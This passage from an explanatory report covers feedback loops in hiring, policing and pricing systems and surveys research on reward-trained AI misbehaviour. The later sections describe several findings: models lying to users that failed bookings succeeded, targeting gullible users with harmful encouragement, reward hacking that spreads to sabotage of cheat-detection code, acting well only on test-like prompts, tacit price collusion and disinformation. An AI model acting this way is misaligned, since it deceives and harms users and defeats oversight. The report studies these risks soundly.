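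Paying attention to results did not help the models discover real differences either. In another version of the game, each group was best at one category of job, with a success rate of 90 per cent, and worst at another, with 75 per cent. Afterwards, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash named the best group for a job 26.3 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. When the number of vacancies was doubled to 80, the figure was 26.2 per cent. The test was hard, because 80 vacancies allow an average of only five hires for each combination of group and job category. Even an ideal learner would often have been wrong, though it would also have treated its evidence as weak.

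### Which remedies worked

The simplest remedies are instructions. Wu and colleagues tried asking the model to be fair, telling it that it valued equality and fairness, and describing Toma City as a place that valued diversity. These changes sometimes reduced the sorting, but only slightly.

Changing the reward worked far better. The researchers offered a bonus for variety:

bonus = 1 / (1 + earlier hires from the same group in the same job category)

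If a model fills ten vacancies in one category from a single group, the bonuses add up to 2.9 points. If it spreads the hires as evenly as possible over the four groups, they add up to 6.7. Good hires are expected to earn 9 points in both cases, so exploring more groups raises the expected total. With this bonus, almost every model had lower bias scores than both random choice and people who had the same incentive. The exception was Gemini, which remained biased.

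Outside the game, the bonus lowers the success rate when different groups really are suited to different jobs, because it penalises correct choices. An employer that gave its system a bonus based on a person's race or sex might also be committing disparate treatment. A bonus for uncertainty about an individual applicant avoids that legal problem because it does not refer to the applicant's group.

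Giving the models more relevant information about each person also helped. In the refugee task, adding age and education lowered the index by an average of 0.70, while adding hair colour and the shape of a tattoo lowered it by 0.42. The models could then attribute a success to something other than ethnic origin, though Gemini and Claude still scored around 0.7. These details were random and had no effect on success, so the models may have spread their false conclusions over more variables, and a system that stops sorting by ethnic group might start sorting by age.

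Making success rare encouraged exploration too. With a success rate of 10 per cent, Llama 4 Maverick's index was 1.23 when it answered directly but only 0.31 when it reasoned first. GPT-4o scored below the random score when it answered directly, but its index rose to 0.82 when each job had a success rate that GPT-4o itself estimated to be realistic, between 6 and 87 per cent. Employers can't make their vacancies harder to fill well just to make a model explore, so this result helps explain the cause more than it offers a remedy.

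### Learning within a conversation

The models in the hiring game learned without any change to their weights. Their earlier recommendations and points stayed in the conversation and influenced each new answer. This differs from reinforcement learning as a training method, although the decision problem is the same kind of bandit problem. What the model has learned is lost when a new conversation starts, unless the hiring assistant stores notes on its past decisions. If a developer trained the model on the results, the learned preference could become part of the weights.

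The scores come from models such as GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which their makers have since replaced. *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, published later, in October 2026, tested related behaviour in up to 15 models as members of two groups with arbitrary names. In a task where agents lost any points they gave to others, the names alone led them to favour their own group by about 2 points out of 10. Experience had a larger effect, which grew over up to 20 rounds of interaction before levelling off, and reached roughly 3.5 to 8 points in 11 of the 15 models.

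The agents there mostly copied the behaviour they observed and extended it to strangers with the same label, which is a different explanation from under-exploration. If an agent could track an individual's reputation, this outweighed the label. *Your AI Bosses Are Still Prejudiced* (2025) also reports that stereotypes arose as language-model agents interacted, across several types of model. Together, these results make it likely that newer models can still develop group preferences from experience, but they do not show how those models would score in the hiring game.

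### Police patrols and the records they produce

A police department that sends officers wherever its records show the most crime has the same problem as the hiring system, because officers discover crime only where they go. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, worked out the consequences with an urn model, a standard tool in probability theory. The urn contains red balls for region A and black balls for region B, one for each crime on record. Every day:

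1. The system draws a ball at random and sends its only officer to the region of that colour.
2. It puts the ball back.
3. If the officer discovers a crime, the system adds another ball of the same colour.

The share of red balls is both the system's estimate of region A's share of crime and the probability that the officer goes there. Ideally, a region with 60 per cent of the crime would get 60 per cent of the patrols. In the model, an officer discovers crime at its true rate, which is a favourable assumption about the police.

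Suppose the two regions have the same crime rate, but region A currently gets 60 per cent of patrols. It will then also supply about 60 per cent of new records, which seem to confirm the split. The same would happen at any other split, so new records do not correct an unequal one. In the long run, region A's share of patrols settles at a random value from a beta distribution, whose shape depends only on the numbers of balls at the start. With one ball of each colour, every split is equally likely, and there is a 40 per cent chance that one region ends up with more than 80 per cent of patrols. If the urn starts with 60 red and 40 black balls, perhaps because officers used to patrol region A more, region A's final share will probably be between 50 and 70 per cent.

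If the crime rates differ, the system eventually sends every patrol to the region with more crime. Let the rates be λ_A and λ_B and the current numbers of balls n_A and n_B. The probability that the next new ball belongs to region A is

n_A λ_A / (n_A λ_A + n_B λ_B)

With rates of 10 and 11 per cent, the odds that a new record comes from region B are always 1.1 times the odds that the officer goes there. Each new record therefore tends to shift patrols further towards B. Ensign and colleagues prove that this continues until B gets all the patrols, although its fair share would be 52 per cent.

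The theorem describes the very long run, and the urn formula implies that regions with similar rates take an extremely long time to reach the outcome it predicts. Starting from 100 records for each region, B would typically receive 60 per cent of patrols after about 14,000 further recorded crimes, and 90 per cent only after trillions. With rates of 10 and 20 per cent, B would reach 90 per cent after about 8,800, although it has only 67 per cent of the crime. When regions have similar rates, an old imbalance that never disappears is therefore a bigger practical danger than one region receiving all the patrols.

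### Crimes that residents report

Residents also report crimes, and their calls do not depend on where the officer was that day. If both kinds of record are accurate, the calls pull patrols back towards the true crime rates, but they do not cancel the loop. The formula in Ensign and colleagues gives these results when region B has twice as much crime as region A:

| Weight of residents' reports in the data | Region B's long-run share of patrols |
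|---|---|
| 0% | 100% |
| 10% | 91% |
| 50% | 73% |
| 100% | 67% (its share of crime) |

Even a small weight on residents' reports prevents one region from receiving all the patrols. The remaining error is largest where the regions differ most in discovered crime, which is also where a department has most reason to use prediction. Residents' reports can also be biased, and Ensign and colleagues point to considerable evidence that reporting varies by area and type of crime. If people in one district distrust the police and rarely call them, giving calls more weight would send too few patrols there.

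### Correcting the police data

The correction they propose is to discard some of the crimes that officers discover. After the officer finds a crime, the system draws another ball and adds the new record only if the two balls have different colours. If region A gets 90 per cent of patrols, the system drops 90 per cent of the crimes its officers find there and only 10 per cent of those they find in region B. With x as region A's share of patrols, the chances of adding a record are:

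- x × λ_A × (1 − x) for region A
- (1 − x) × λ_B × x for region B

The factor x(1 − x) is the same in both, so new records now arrive in the ratio of the true crime rates. Instead of discarding data, a department could give each record less weight the more often officers visit the region. Survey statisticians weight responses in the same way when some people are more likely than others to be in a sample.

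Ensign and colleagues tested the correction on data from Oakland, California, using the region with the most recorded drug crime (609 incidents) and a randomly chosen region with 7. The police records differed by a factor of 87, but estimates of drug use from public health data differed by a factor of only 1.6, with 3.69 daily incidents in the first region and 2.36 in the second. In proportion to drug use, the first region should have received 61 per cent of the patrols divided between the two. When the urn learned only from crimes that officers discovered, it moved towards sending every patrol to that region, whereas with the correction it approached the 61 per cent share.

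They also simulated PredPol, a commercial program used by police in Los Angeles and other cities. It assumes that a crime, like an earthquake, makes others nearby more likely. Over 300 simulated years, its deployments varied widely from run to run and did not settle at the right rates. Filtering the data it received, without changing the program, brought the deployments close to those rates on average, though they remained noisy.

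The simulations covered two regions at a time and used estimates of drug use, so they do not measure PredPol's effect on any actual neighbourhood. They are strong evidence that accurate records can mislead such a program. The evidence for the repair is weaker, because it depends on officers discovering crime at its true rate. If officers search people more aggressively in one region, discarding records in proportion to patrols will not correct for that.

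### Five ways a decision can affect later decisions

Gaps in the records are only one way in which a decision can come back to affect the system that made it. Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023), in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, reviewed 24 papers and distinguished five kinds of loop according to what the decision changes. A bank that lends money can set off all of them:

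| Loop | What the decision changes | Example in lending |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The data for retraining | The bank sees repayments only from people who got a loan |
| Sampling | Who takes part | People from a group that the bank often rejects stop applying |
| Individual | A person's real situation | A loan, or the lack of one, changes someone's ability to repay in future |
| Feature | The information on file | Repaying a loan raises the borrower's credit score |
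| Outcome | The result that the system predicts | A high interest rate makes default more likely |

The hiring example, the Toma City games and the police urn are all model loops. Exploration suits them because the missing facts exist and the system only has to collect them.

An outcome loop can make a false belief come true. Suppose that 10 per cent of borrowers in each of two groups default at the ordinary interest rate. The bank wrongly considers the second group riskier and charges it a higher rate, at which 14 per cent default. The bank then retrains its model on records in which the second group defaults more often. An auditor who compares the model's predictions with repayments will find the predictions accurate. Lending to more people from the second group at the higher rate would only add to the misleading evidence. The bank would have to offer some of them the ordinary rate to discover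 its mistake.

In a sampling loop, people whom a system serves badly drop out of its data. Pagan and colleagues cite research showing that voice assistants understand native speakers better than non-native ones. If non-native speakers stop using the product, the company collects even less of their speech, and the next version may serve them worse. The product's average rating might rise because dissatisfied customers have left.

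Pagan and colleagues simulated this kind of loss on a platform with 1,000 users in two groups. The second group was, on average, less interested in a particular item. Users left if the platform did not recommend the item to them, and each newcomer was more likely to belong to whichever group was already larger. The second group shrank from 504 people to 89. The groups differed in interest from the start, and the feedback loop turned that difference into a large gap in size.

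Individual loops may be the hardest to undo, because the data can be accurate. In another simulation, recommendations gradually changed users' interests. People who started with a strong interest in the item saw it more often and became more interested, while the others lost interest. The gap between the two groups widened, and an accurate measurement of their interests would then have justified treating them differently.

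Loops can also remove bias. In one simulation of a feature loop, the platform at first underestimated the second group's interest by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. New clicks replaced the inaccurate information, and the bias fell to about zero. This kind of loop helps when the system's decisions produce accurate information about the people it misjudged. In the police urn model, decisions instead produce the least data where the estimates most need checking.

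People may also deliberately change their behavior in response to a system. If inspectors rarely visit some sites, rule-breaking there may increase, while frequent inspections can deter it elsewhere. Old records then understate the problem at the neglected sites, so an inspection agency has a reason to keep visiting them even if its model makes high-confidence predictions about them.

### What exploration costs, and who pays

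When a system explores, people bear the consequences. A lender that explores may give a loan to someone who cannot repay it. A tax authority that audits at random will take up honest taxpayers' time. Henderson and colleagues warn that too much exploration by public agencies wastes resources, and that methods that work well in advertising may be unsuitable for government.

Exploring often causes few extra failures, however, and none if the groups are equally good. Suppose that 90 per cent of hires from one group succeed and 80 per cent from another, and that the system makes 10 per cent of its choices at random. Out of 1,000 hires, about 50 more will come from the second group than if the system never explored, and about five more will fail. Those extra hires help check whether the system's estimate for the second group is still right. Such checks are less worthwhile and do more harm when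 a single failure is grave, as with a medical treatment.

The case for exploring also depends on whether the decision gives people a benefit or a burden. When a recruiter explores, an overlooked applicant gets an interview, and any loss falls mostly on the employer and the applicant who would otherwise have had that interview. When a police department explores, residents of a quiet area get extra patrols they may not want. Random patrols can still be fairer than patrols that keep returning to the same neighbourhood, but they don't offer residents an opportunity the way an interview does.

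Many institutions already explore, though they don't use that term. The US Environmental Protection Agency, for example, must decide which companies to investigate, and may choose some at random. Henderson and colleagues argue that a formal algorithm could reduce the random sampling an agency needs. It would also make the trade-off visible, so that officials could adjust it as results arrived. The researchers compare this approach with adaptive clinical trials, which limit the number of patients who receive an ineffective treatment. Random choices also make it possible to measure a decision's effects, because chance alone determines whom it affects.

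The best evidence from a real employer is the hiring study by Li and colleagues. They estimate that exploring would slightly reduce hires per interview for an employer that already uses an accurate supervised model, but could increase both hires and diversity for one that relies on recruiters.

Li and colleagues report that the exploring algorithm also adapted better when they simulated changes in applicant quality over time. A supervised model that has stopped selecting a group gets no new data to show that the group has improved. But the researchers reconstructed all these results from the company's records, and only a field experiment would show how recruiters respond to unfamiliar candidates. Advertising platforms face the same trade-off when they choose who sees a job ad.

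### Exploration with biased feedback

Exploration works only if the system gets accurate feedback about the people it tries. In *On Mitigating Affinity Bias through Bandits with Evolving Biased Feedback*, Faw, Caramanis and Hoffmann (2025) study hiring in which feedback is biased because people tend to favour others like themselves, and those already hired judge later candidates. In a simple version of their model, the feedback about a group equals its true value multiplied by its share of past hires. If group A has a true value of 0.6 but only 20 per cent of past hires, it appears to be worth 0.12. Group B, with a true value of 0.4 and 80 per cent of past hires, appears to be worth 0.32. Hiring more people from group B increases its share of past hires, which raises its apparent value further.

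Standard bandit algorithms can fail here even though they explore. UCB, for example, adds an uncertainty bonus to each group's estimated value. But if it picks the worse group early on, that group's feedback may improve, and UCB may keep choosing it indefinitely. Dividing the feedback by the known bias does not solve the problem, because it also magnifies random error. If a group makes up 10 per cent of past hires, the correction multiplies the variance of that group's estimate by 100.

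Faw and colleagues show that choosing groups in turn works much better. Their algorithm chooses every group equally often within a round, then drops any group whose average is clearly behind. Each round uses more samples than the last, so a smaller gap is enough to drop a group. Equal turns gradually even out the groups' shares of past hires, which makes the bias nearly the same for all of them and the comparison fair. The algorithm does not need to know how strong the bias is, and over a long enough period it performs nearly as well as the best possible method.

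An employer would find this hard to copy because the guarantee requires a large number of hires and the model treats everyone in a group as interchangeable. If the groups were defined by race or sex, the algorithm could eventually stop selecting from one of them because of its average, which would be unlawful discrimination even if the average were correct. The method is easier to defend when the groups are people with the same skills or from the same school, which the model also allows. It then means giving each kind of candidate a fair number of chances before trusting the committee's opinion of them.

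## How rewards teach unlawful conduct that no example showed

Exploration can lead a hiring system back to good applicants it had stopped selecting, but it can also lead a system to a strategy that breaks the law. Composer, Cursor's programming model, learned to avoid a penalty by issuing invalid commands. That trick was lawful, but if the reward is profit, votes or a user's thumbs-up, the strategies that earn the most reward may include overcharging or deceiving people.

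Economists have studied this problem most closely in pricing. Competitors that agree to keep prices high form a cartel, which is illegal in most countries. Sometimes competitors can keep prices high without any agreement, because each expects a price cut to start a price war, and economists call this tacit collusion. In laboratory experiments, people playing the sellers often collude this way in pairs, but much less often in groups of three or more.

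### Two pricing programs that learn from profit

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, let pricing programs compete in a simulated market. The programs used Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning that keeps a table of estimates. Each cell, Q(s, a), estimates the total profit that will follow from charging price a in situation s. After each period, a program updates only the cell it has just used:

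new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [π + δ × max Q(s′, a′)]

Here π is the profit just earned, s′ is the new situation, and max Q(s′, a′) is the highest estimate in the table for that situation. The learning rate α, 0.15 in the main experiment, sets how far one period's result moves the estimate. The discount factor δ, 0.95, makes each period's profit count slightly less than the previous period's.

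A situation consisted of the two prices from the previous period. Each program could choose among 15 prices, so its table covered 225 situations and had 3,375 cells. At first the programs picked prices at random, and the chance of a random pick then fell exponentially towards zero. They had no information about demand, no way to communicate, and no instruction to cooperate. A session ended when, for both programs, the highest-valued price in every situation had stayed the same for 100,000 periods.

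The product cost 1 to supply. The competitive price, at which neither seller could earn more in a single period by changing its own price, was about 1.47. A monopolist that owned both sellers would have charged about 1.92. Calvano and colleagues measured the result as

profit gain = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

which is 0 under competition and 1 under full monopoly. It averaged 85 per cent over 1,000 sessions of the main experiment, and stayed between 70 and 90 per cent when the researchers varied the rates of learning and exploration. With three sellers it was 64 per cent, and with four it was 56 per cent.

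Whether undercutting pays depends on how the rival reacts. Suppose both sellers charge 1.78, a common outcome in these sessions. The demand model then gives each of them a profit of 0.323 per period. If one drops its price to 1.62, it earns 0.355 in that period. The total values, with later profits discounted, are:

| What happens | Value to the seller |
|---|---|
| Both keep charging 1.78 | 6.46 |
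| It undercuts once and the rival does not react | 6.49 |
| It undercuts once, both charge 1.54 in the next period, then both return to 1.78 | 6.42 |

A single period of low prices is enough to make the undercut a mistake.

The researchers forced one trained program to cut its price for one period, then let both programs continue as usual. The rival cut its own price in the next period, typically from 1.78 to about 1.54, and both prices usually recovered within five to seven periods. The forced cut was unprofitable in more than 95 per cent of cases. When δ was only 0.35, a future price war mattered little, and the profit gain fell to 16 per cent. Calvano and colleagues concluded that the programs had learned to collude, because retaliation removed the incentive to undercut.

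### The dispute over punishment

This interpretation is now in doubt. In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) trained 1,024 pairs of programs in the same market and found the same high prices and the same price war after a forced cut. But when they forced one program to raise its price, the rival still cut its own price in 960 of the pairs. A seller trying to protect a high price would have no reason to retaliate against a higher one.

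They also traced each pair's prices from all 225 situations. In 89 per cent of pairs, every situation led back to the same price or cycle of prices. Prices in such a pair recover after any disturbance, so recovery after an undercut is weak evidence of a rule against undercutting.

In the last test, a one-period price cut lost money in 92 per cent of pairs, much as Calvano and colleagues had found. But the best longer plan of price changes, which took the rival's reactions into account, raised a program's profit by 17.5 per cent on average. In a check on five pairs trained until their behaviour was stable, as in the original study, the gain was 10.4 per cent. The programs had stopped exploring without finding these plans.

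Calvano and colleagues found that after a small forced price cut, both programs cut their prices further before recovering. This suggests retaliation, because a system merely drifting back to its resting point would be unlikely to cut further first. Still, the newer tests are stronger evidence about what the programs had learned, because they cover every situation and the best possible deviation. The programs reliably reach high prices in this market, but their retaliation deters only the simplest kind of undercutting.

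High prices can arise even without retaliation. In *Learning to Charge More*, Chica, Guo and Lerman (2025) prove that Q-learning sellers have a positive probability of settling permanently on a high price. This can happen if they all charge that price throughout the exploration phase, because they then never learn that undercutting is more profitable. They can also settle on the competitive price in the same way. A hiring system that stops hiring from a group after one bad hire makes the same kind of mistake, because it never learns how other members of that group would perform.

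### Slow learning and other algorithms

Q-learning is slow. At medium settings, the programs needed about 850,000 periods to settle, which would take about eight years if each period lasted five minutes. Calvano and colleagues reply that prices begin to rise much earlier, and that companies could train their programs in simulation before using them.

Training in simulation only partly prepares a pricing program to coordinate in a real market, because the program learns to coordinate with a particular partner. When Calvano and colleagues matched trained programs with new partners, the profit gain dropped from 85 to about 20 per cent, then recovered much of the loss in less than a tenth of the original training time. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso switched learning off before swapping partners, and their price index fell from 0.67 to 0.13, where 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the monopoly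 price. A program trained in simulation would therefore have to keep learning in the real market before it could sustain high prices with a new competitor.

It is also unclear how many companies use anything like these programs. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) notes that most experiments rely on Q-learning, although there is no evidence that it is especially common in real pricing. A firm could get the same effect without any learning. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) points out that a firm might simply program a rule that punishes a price cut for one period and then forgives it.

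Other algorithms often compete. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) paired seven standard learning methods in a market where the cheaper seller gets all the customers. After 10 million periods, prices were competitive in 20 of the 21 pairings that did not involve UCB, the algorithm with the uncertainty bonus. One of these 20 paired two sellers using PPO, a reinforcement learning method that developers also use to train language models. UCB was the main exception, and two UCB sellers kept prices near the maximum.

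The number of available prices also affects the result. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso raised it from 15 to 200 and kept the amount of training the same, their price index fell from 0.64 to 0.23. Prices were still above the competitive level, but by much less. These simulations show that a profit reward can produce collusive prices, but not that it usually will.

### Language models that set prices

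Language models avoid slow training because they can set plausible prices from the first day. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two copies of GPT-4 compete in the market that Calvano and colleagues had used. Each copy's instructions were to maximise long-run profit and did not mention cooperation. Each copy received both sellers' prices for the last 100 periods and wrote notes for its next decision.

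Within 300 periods, prices were above the competitive level. Small changes in the wording of the instructions had a large effect. Profits came close to the monopoly level when the instructions repeated that profit was the main goal. Prices were lower, though still above the competitive level, when they mentioned that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales. GPT-5.2, a much later model, also reached high prices.

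To look for a cause, the researchers then reset the simulation to an earlier period, replaced a model's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and ran it again. Prices rose, which shows that a concern about price wars can keep prices high, but not how the models acquired that concern. As in the Toma City hiring game, the models learned within a conversation, and no reward for profit changed their weights. The tendency must come from their earlier training, but Fish and colleagues could not tell which part.

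Real competitors differ more than two copies of one model. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, varied the sellers, using the open model DeepSeek-R1:

| Sellers | Prices above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two models told to maximise long-run profit | 22% |
| One long-run and one short-run model | 10% |
| Two models, one with less market data | 7% |
| One model and one Q-learning program | 2–8% |
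| Three long-run models | 36% |
| Four long-run models | 11% |
| Five long-run models | 3% |

Most differences between sellers weakened the effect, but a difference in model size did not. When a larger model competed with a smaller one, the larger model set the price level, the smaller one followed, and prices ended up 21 per cent above the competitive level.

The way a company connects the model to its market also affects prices. Bichler and colleagues found high prices when models received the full price history, including the rival's prices, and set a new price every period. Prices moved towards the competitive level when the models received only summaries and revised their pricing plan every 25 periods. An inspector who examines only the model and its instructions could therefore miss the feature that determines prices.

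Several airlines, including Delta, have adopted pricing tools based on generative AI. According to Keppo and colleagues, such systems are too new for researchers to have large-scale data on their effects.

### Petrol stations in Germany

The best field evidence comes from older pricing software. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) studied petrol stations in Germany, which must report their prices to a public database. Commercial software that learns from past prices and sales became widely available in Germany in 2017.

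The researchers did not know which stations had bought the software, so they inferred it from the stations' behaviour. Clark and Ershov (2023) describe the method in an article also called *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*. The researchers counted a station as an adopter if at least two of four measures, including how often it changed prices and how fast it responded to competitors, changed abruptly within four weeks. About 20 per cent of stations met this test, and most of the changes came in the summer of 2017, as one would expect if the software had caused them.

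Stations that buy software may differ from those that don't, so the researchers used adoption across a station's whole brand to predict whether that station had adopted it. This works if the brand's decision affects the station's margins only through the software.

Adopting the pricing software raised margins by about 15 per cent on average, but stations without nearby competitors saw no increase. If the software had merely been better at judging what customers would pay, it should have helped those stations too. In areas with two or three stations, margins rose by almost 40 per cent where every station had adopted it, but did not rise where only some had. Once every station in an area had adopted the software, each was also more likely to match a competitor's price cut immediately.

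The pattern suggests that the software weakened competition, though the size of the effect is less certain. An early draft by Assad put the increase at 9 per cent on average and 28 per cent in two-station markets. The software's workings are secret. Some of it probably used reinforcement learning, but the study cannot show that the programs discovered collusion by trial and error. Competing stations may also have bought the same product, which could have coordinated their prices. Clark and Ershov say they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any of the companies.

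### Where competition law stands

Competition law generally prohibits agreements between competitors, not high prices in themselves. Clark and Ershov concluded in 2023 that a company does not violate the competition statutes of most jurisdictions by independently adopting pricing software, even if that software then coordinates tacitly with competitors' software.

Legal action since then has mainly concerned competitors that share software or data. Tenants and others filed more than 20 lawsuits in 2022 and 2023 against RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. The US Justice Department's case against the company targeted the exchange of information between landlords. In a similar dispute over Las Vegas hotels, *Gibson v. Cendyn*, a federal appeals court ruled in 2025 that the hotels had not restrained trade merely by each licensing the same pricing software. California's Assembly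 Bill 325, in force since January 2026, covers pricing algorithms that two or more companies use and that draw on competitors' data. The law bars companies from using such an algorithm as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade, or coercing others into following its prices.

None of this clearly covers two sellers whose separate programs learn from public prices, because there is no agreement to prove. But officials have warned companies not to rely on that. Fish and colleagues quote a 2026 speech by Daniel Glad of the Justice Department, who said that "'The model did it' is not compliance". The speech does not change the law, but it suggests that not knowing how a program sets prices will be a poor defence.

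Calvano and colleagues propose that authorities obtain suspect programs and test them in a simulated version of the market, which is impossible with human managers. The later findings affect how to design such a test. If an authority forced only a price cut, a program could appear to punish undercutting even if it would respond to a price rise in the same way. An authority that tested a program against a new competitor might see no coordination, so it would need to test the rivals' programs together.

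### Competing for customers, voters and readers

Deception is easier to classify. Section 5 of the US Federal Trade Commission Act forbids deceptive business practices, whether or not competitors cooperate. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested whether language models become more deceptive when training rewards them for winning over an audience. They used two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, and three tasks: sales pitches for real products, statements for real election candidates, and social media posts about real news stories. The sales version worked like this:

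1. The model writes two pitches for the same product.
2. Twenty simulated customers, all played by GPT-4o-mini with different personal descriptions, choose between them.
3. The model learns to imitate the winning pitch. In a second version of the training, it also learns to predict the customers' comments.

The instructions told the models to stay truthful. Another model, GPT-4o, then checked their messages for misconduct. These are the results for the second version of the training:

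| Share of messages with | Qwen, before and after | Llama, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | 0.91% → 1.27% (+40%) | 2.28% → 2.60% (+14%) |
| Disinformation in campaign statements | 5.70% → 7.23% (+27%) | 5.08% → 6.41% (+26%) |
| Populist rhetoric in campaign statements | 26.69% → 29.87% (+12%) | 23.02% → 24.97% (+8%) |
| Disinformation in social media posts | 1.66% → 4.79% (+189%) | 7.78% → 5.53% (−29%) |
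| Encouragement of harmful behaviour in posts | 1.60% → 1.86% (+16%) | 0.98% → 1.37% (+40%) |

The percentages in brackets depend heavily on the starting rate. Disinformation in Qwen's posts rose by 3.1 percentage points, an increase of 189 per cent, because it was rare at the start. Populist rhetoric, which is lawful, rose by 3.2 points in Qwen's campaign statements, but this was an increase of only 12 per cent because it was already common. The 40 per cent rise in Llama's harmful encouragement amounts to about four more posts in a test set of 1,024, which could easily be chance. The rise in Qwen's disinformation, from about 17 posts to 49, is too large to be easily explained by chance.

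The gains in popularity were modest. Simulated readers preferred the trained Qwen's posts to the original model's in 57.5 per cent of comparisons, and the trained Llama's sales pitches in 55.9 per cent, where 50 per cent would be a tie. Real people chose the trained Llama's pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2 per cent. The preference therefore holds outside the simulation, but nobody measured actual purchases or votes.

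One trained model described a case for a Garmin watch as made of soft silicone, although the product description did not mention silicone. Naming a specific material makes a pitch more attractive, and the simulated customers could not check the claim. The model could learn to make false claims without seeing any in its training examples if it produced one by chance and was rewarded for it.

But winning does not explain every increase. With the simpler version of the training, Qwen's misrepresentation rose from 0.91 to 1.43 per cent, though its pitches sold almost no better than before. Llama's posts became more popular and contained less disinformation. Misconduct rose in 18 of 20 comparisons across both versions of the training, so the general direction is fairly clear. It is less clear how much of the rise came from the audience's choices and how much from further training on model-written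 text.

### Manipulating the few users who reward it

Chatbot users reveal much more about themselves than a customer who reads one advertisement, and training a model on their reactions can teach it to treat different people differently. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small Llama model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. After each round, they collected new ratings for the updated model and trained it again.

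The starting model had been through safety training and almost always behaved well. Within a few rounds of training, it learned different harmful behaviour for different tasks. When a booking tool failed, the model told users that their booking had succeeded, because they could not see the error and gave poor ratings when told about it. When users described a temptation such as drug use and rewarded encouragement, the model encouraged them to give in.

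Since not all users would realistically reward such advice in that second task, the researchers made only some of them susceptible. These users' background descriptions hinted that they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot, while the others came across as independent. Even when only 2 per cent of users were susceptible, the model learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful plans, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It did not need to be told outright that a user was gullible.

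An example with invented ratings shows why this pays. Suppose that susceptible users give harmful encouragement a rating of 1 and good advice 0.2, while other users give them 0 and 0.8:

| The model's behaviour | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Good advice for everyone | 0.788 |
| Harmful encouragement for everyone | 0.020 |
| Harmful encouragement for the susceptible 2%, good advice for the rest | 0.804 |

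Of the available policies, the targeted one earns the highest ratings, though only slightly higher than giving everyone good advice. Training that maximises ratings therefore favours it, and the harm affects too few conversations to change most averages.

The model trained with 2 per cent susceptible users scored no differently from the original model on standard benchmarks for sycophancy and toxic language. These tests missed the behaviour because their questions did not contain the personal cues that set it off. To find it, a tester would need to use conversations like those in training and compare the answers given to different kinds of user.

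Two remedies had limited success. Adding ordinary safety examples improved the benchmark scores but did little to reduce the harmful encouragement, even when these examples made up as much as three-quarters of the training data. Having a second model remove harmful conversations before training often helped. In the booking task, however, the model stopped lying about successful bookings and instead learned to talk users out of travelling, for example by questioning whether they wanted to visit New York in such weather. The second model was worse at detecting this tactic than the lies.

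All the users were simulated, and the researchers designed some of them to be exploitable. The experiments therefore show what training can do with feedback from such users, not how often real users give it. Williams and colleagues argue that a small minority of exploitable users would be enough. They found similar behaviour in Google's Gemma 2 models, the largest of which had 27 billion parameters, but these are small and old by the standards of late 2026. OpenAI's withdrawal of an overly flattering version of GPT-4o in 2025 makes the general concern more concrete.

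Gullibility is not a protected characteristic, so a model that harms gullible users might fall outside most discrimination statutes, like other systems that sort people into new classes. But if the cues it relied on were more common among older or disabled people, which nobody tested in this experiment, its effect could amount to disparate impact.

### From one kind of cheating to others

A model that learns one dishonest strategy may use it only in the task that rewarded it, or it may become less trustworthy in general. Williams and colleagues found that harmful behaviour learned in one version of a task consistently appeared in other versions, and often in different tasks.

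IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes four experiments on this. In one, models answered questions and reported whether their own answers were right. When audits were infrequent, the models learned to claim success regardless of the truth. To see why the frequency matters, suppose a claim of success earns 1 point if nobody checks it, a false claim loses 5 points if an auditor checks it, and admitting a mistake earns nothing. If auditors check a share q of the answers, a false claim earns an average of (1 − q) − 5q, or 1 − 6q, points. Lying therefore has a higher average reward than admitting a mistake whenever auditors check fewer than one answer in six.

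In another experiment, harmful and harmless requests came in different writing styles. The models learned to respond to the style instead of the danger, so they behaved well on prompts that resembled a safety test and badly on others. An auditor who writes formally could therefore approve a model that behaves badly with users who write casually.

A model that had learned one of these exploits was generally better at another or discovered it faster, and a second model trained on a cheating model's output also cheated more. Cheating therefore transferred to some extent between exploits, but this is not evidence that the models became harmful in ways unrelated to earning a reward.

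In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it with rewards on real programming tasks where those tricks worked. The model learned to cheat, and around the same time it began to misbehave in situations that did not involve cheating, for example by cooperating with imaginary criminals. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting cheating, it tried to sabotage the work in 12 per cent of cases, although nothing in the training had rewarded sabotage.

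Ordinary safety training with chat-style prompts made the model behave well in similar chats, but the model still misbehaved when it worked as an agent on programming tasks. More varied safety training worked better, and so did preventing the cheating.

When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable for that task, it still learned to cheat, but most of the wider misconduct did not appear. The reward and the tricks were the same, so the difference must lie in whether cheating was allowed. A model rewarded for breaking a rule may learn to break rules more generally, which is less likely if it has been told that the cheating is acceptable. This explanation fits the results, though the experiment does not prove it.

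The researchers gave the model the knowledge of how to cheat, so the study does not show how often a model would reach this state unaided. It also did not test whether cheating makes a model treat protected groups worse. A company that trains a recruitment assistant by rewarding clicks would have to check for such discrimination separately, even if it had caught the assistant inflating its click count and corrected the reward.

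## Job and housing advertisements: a documented case

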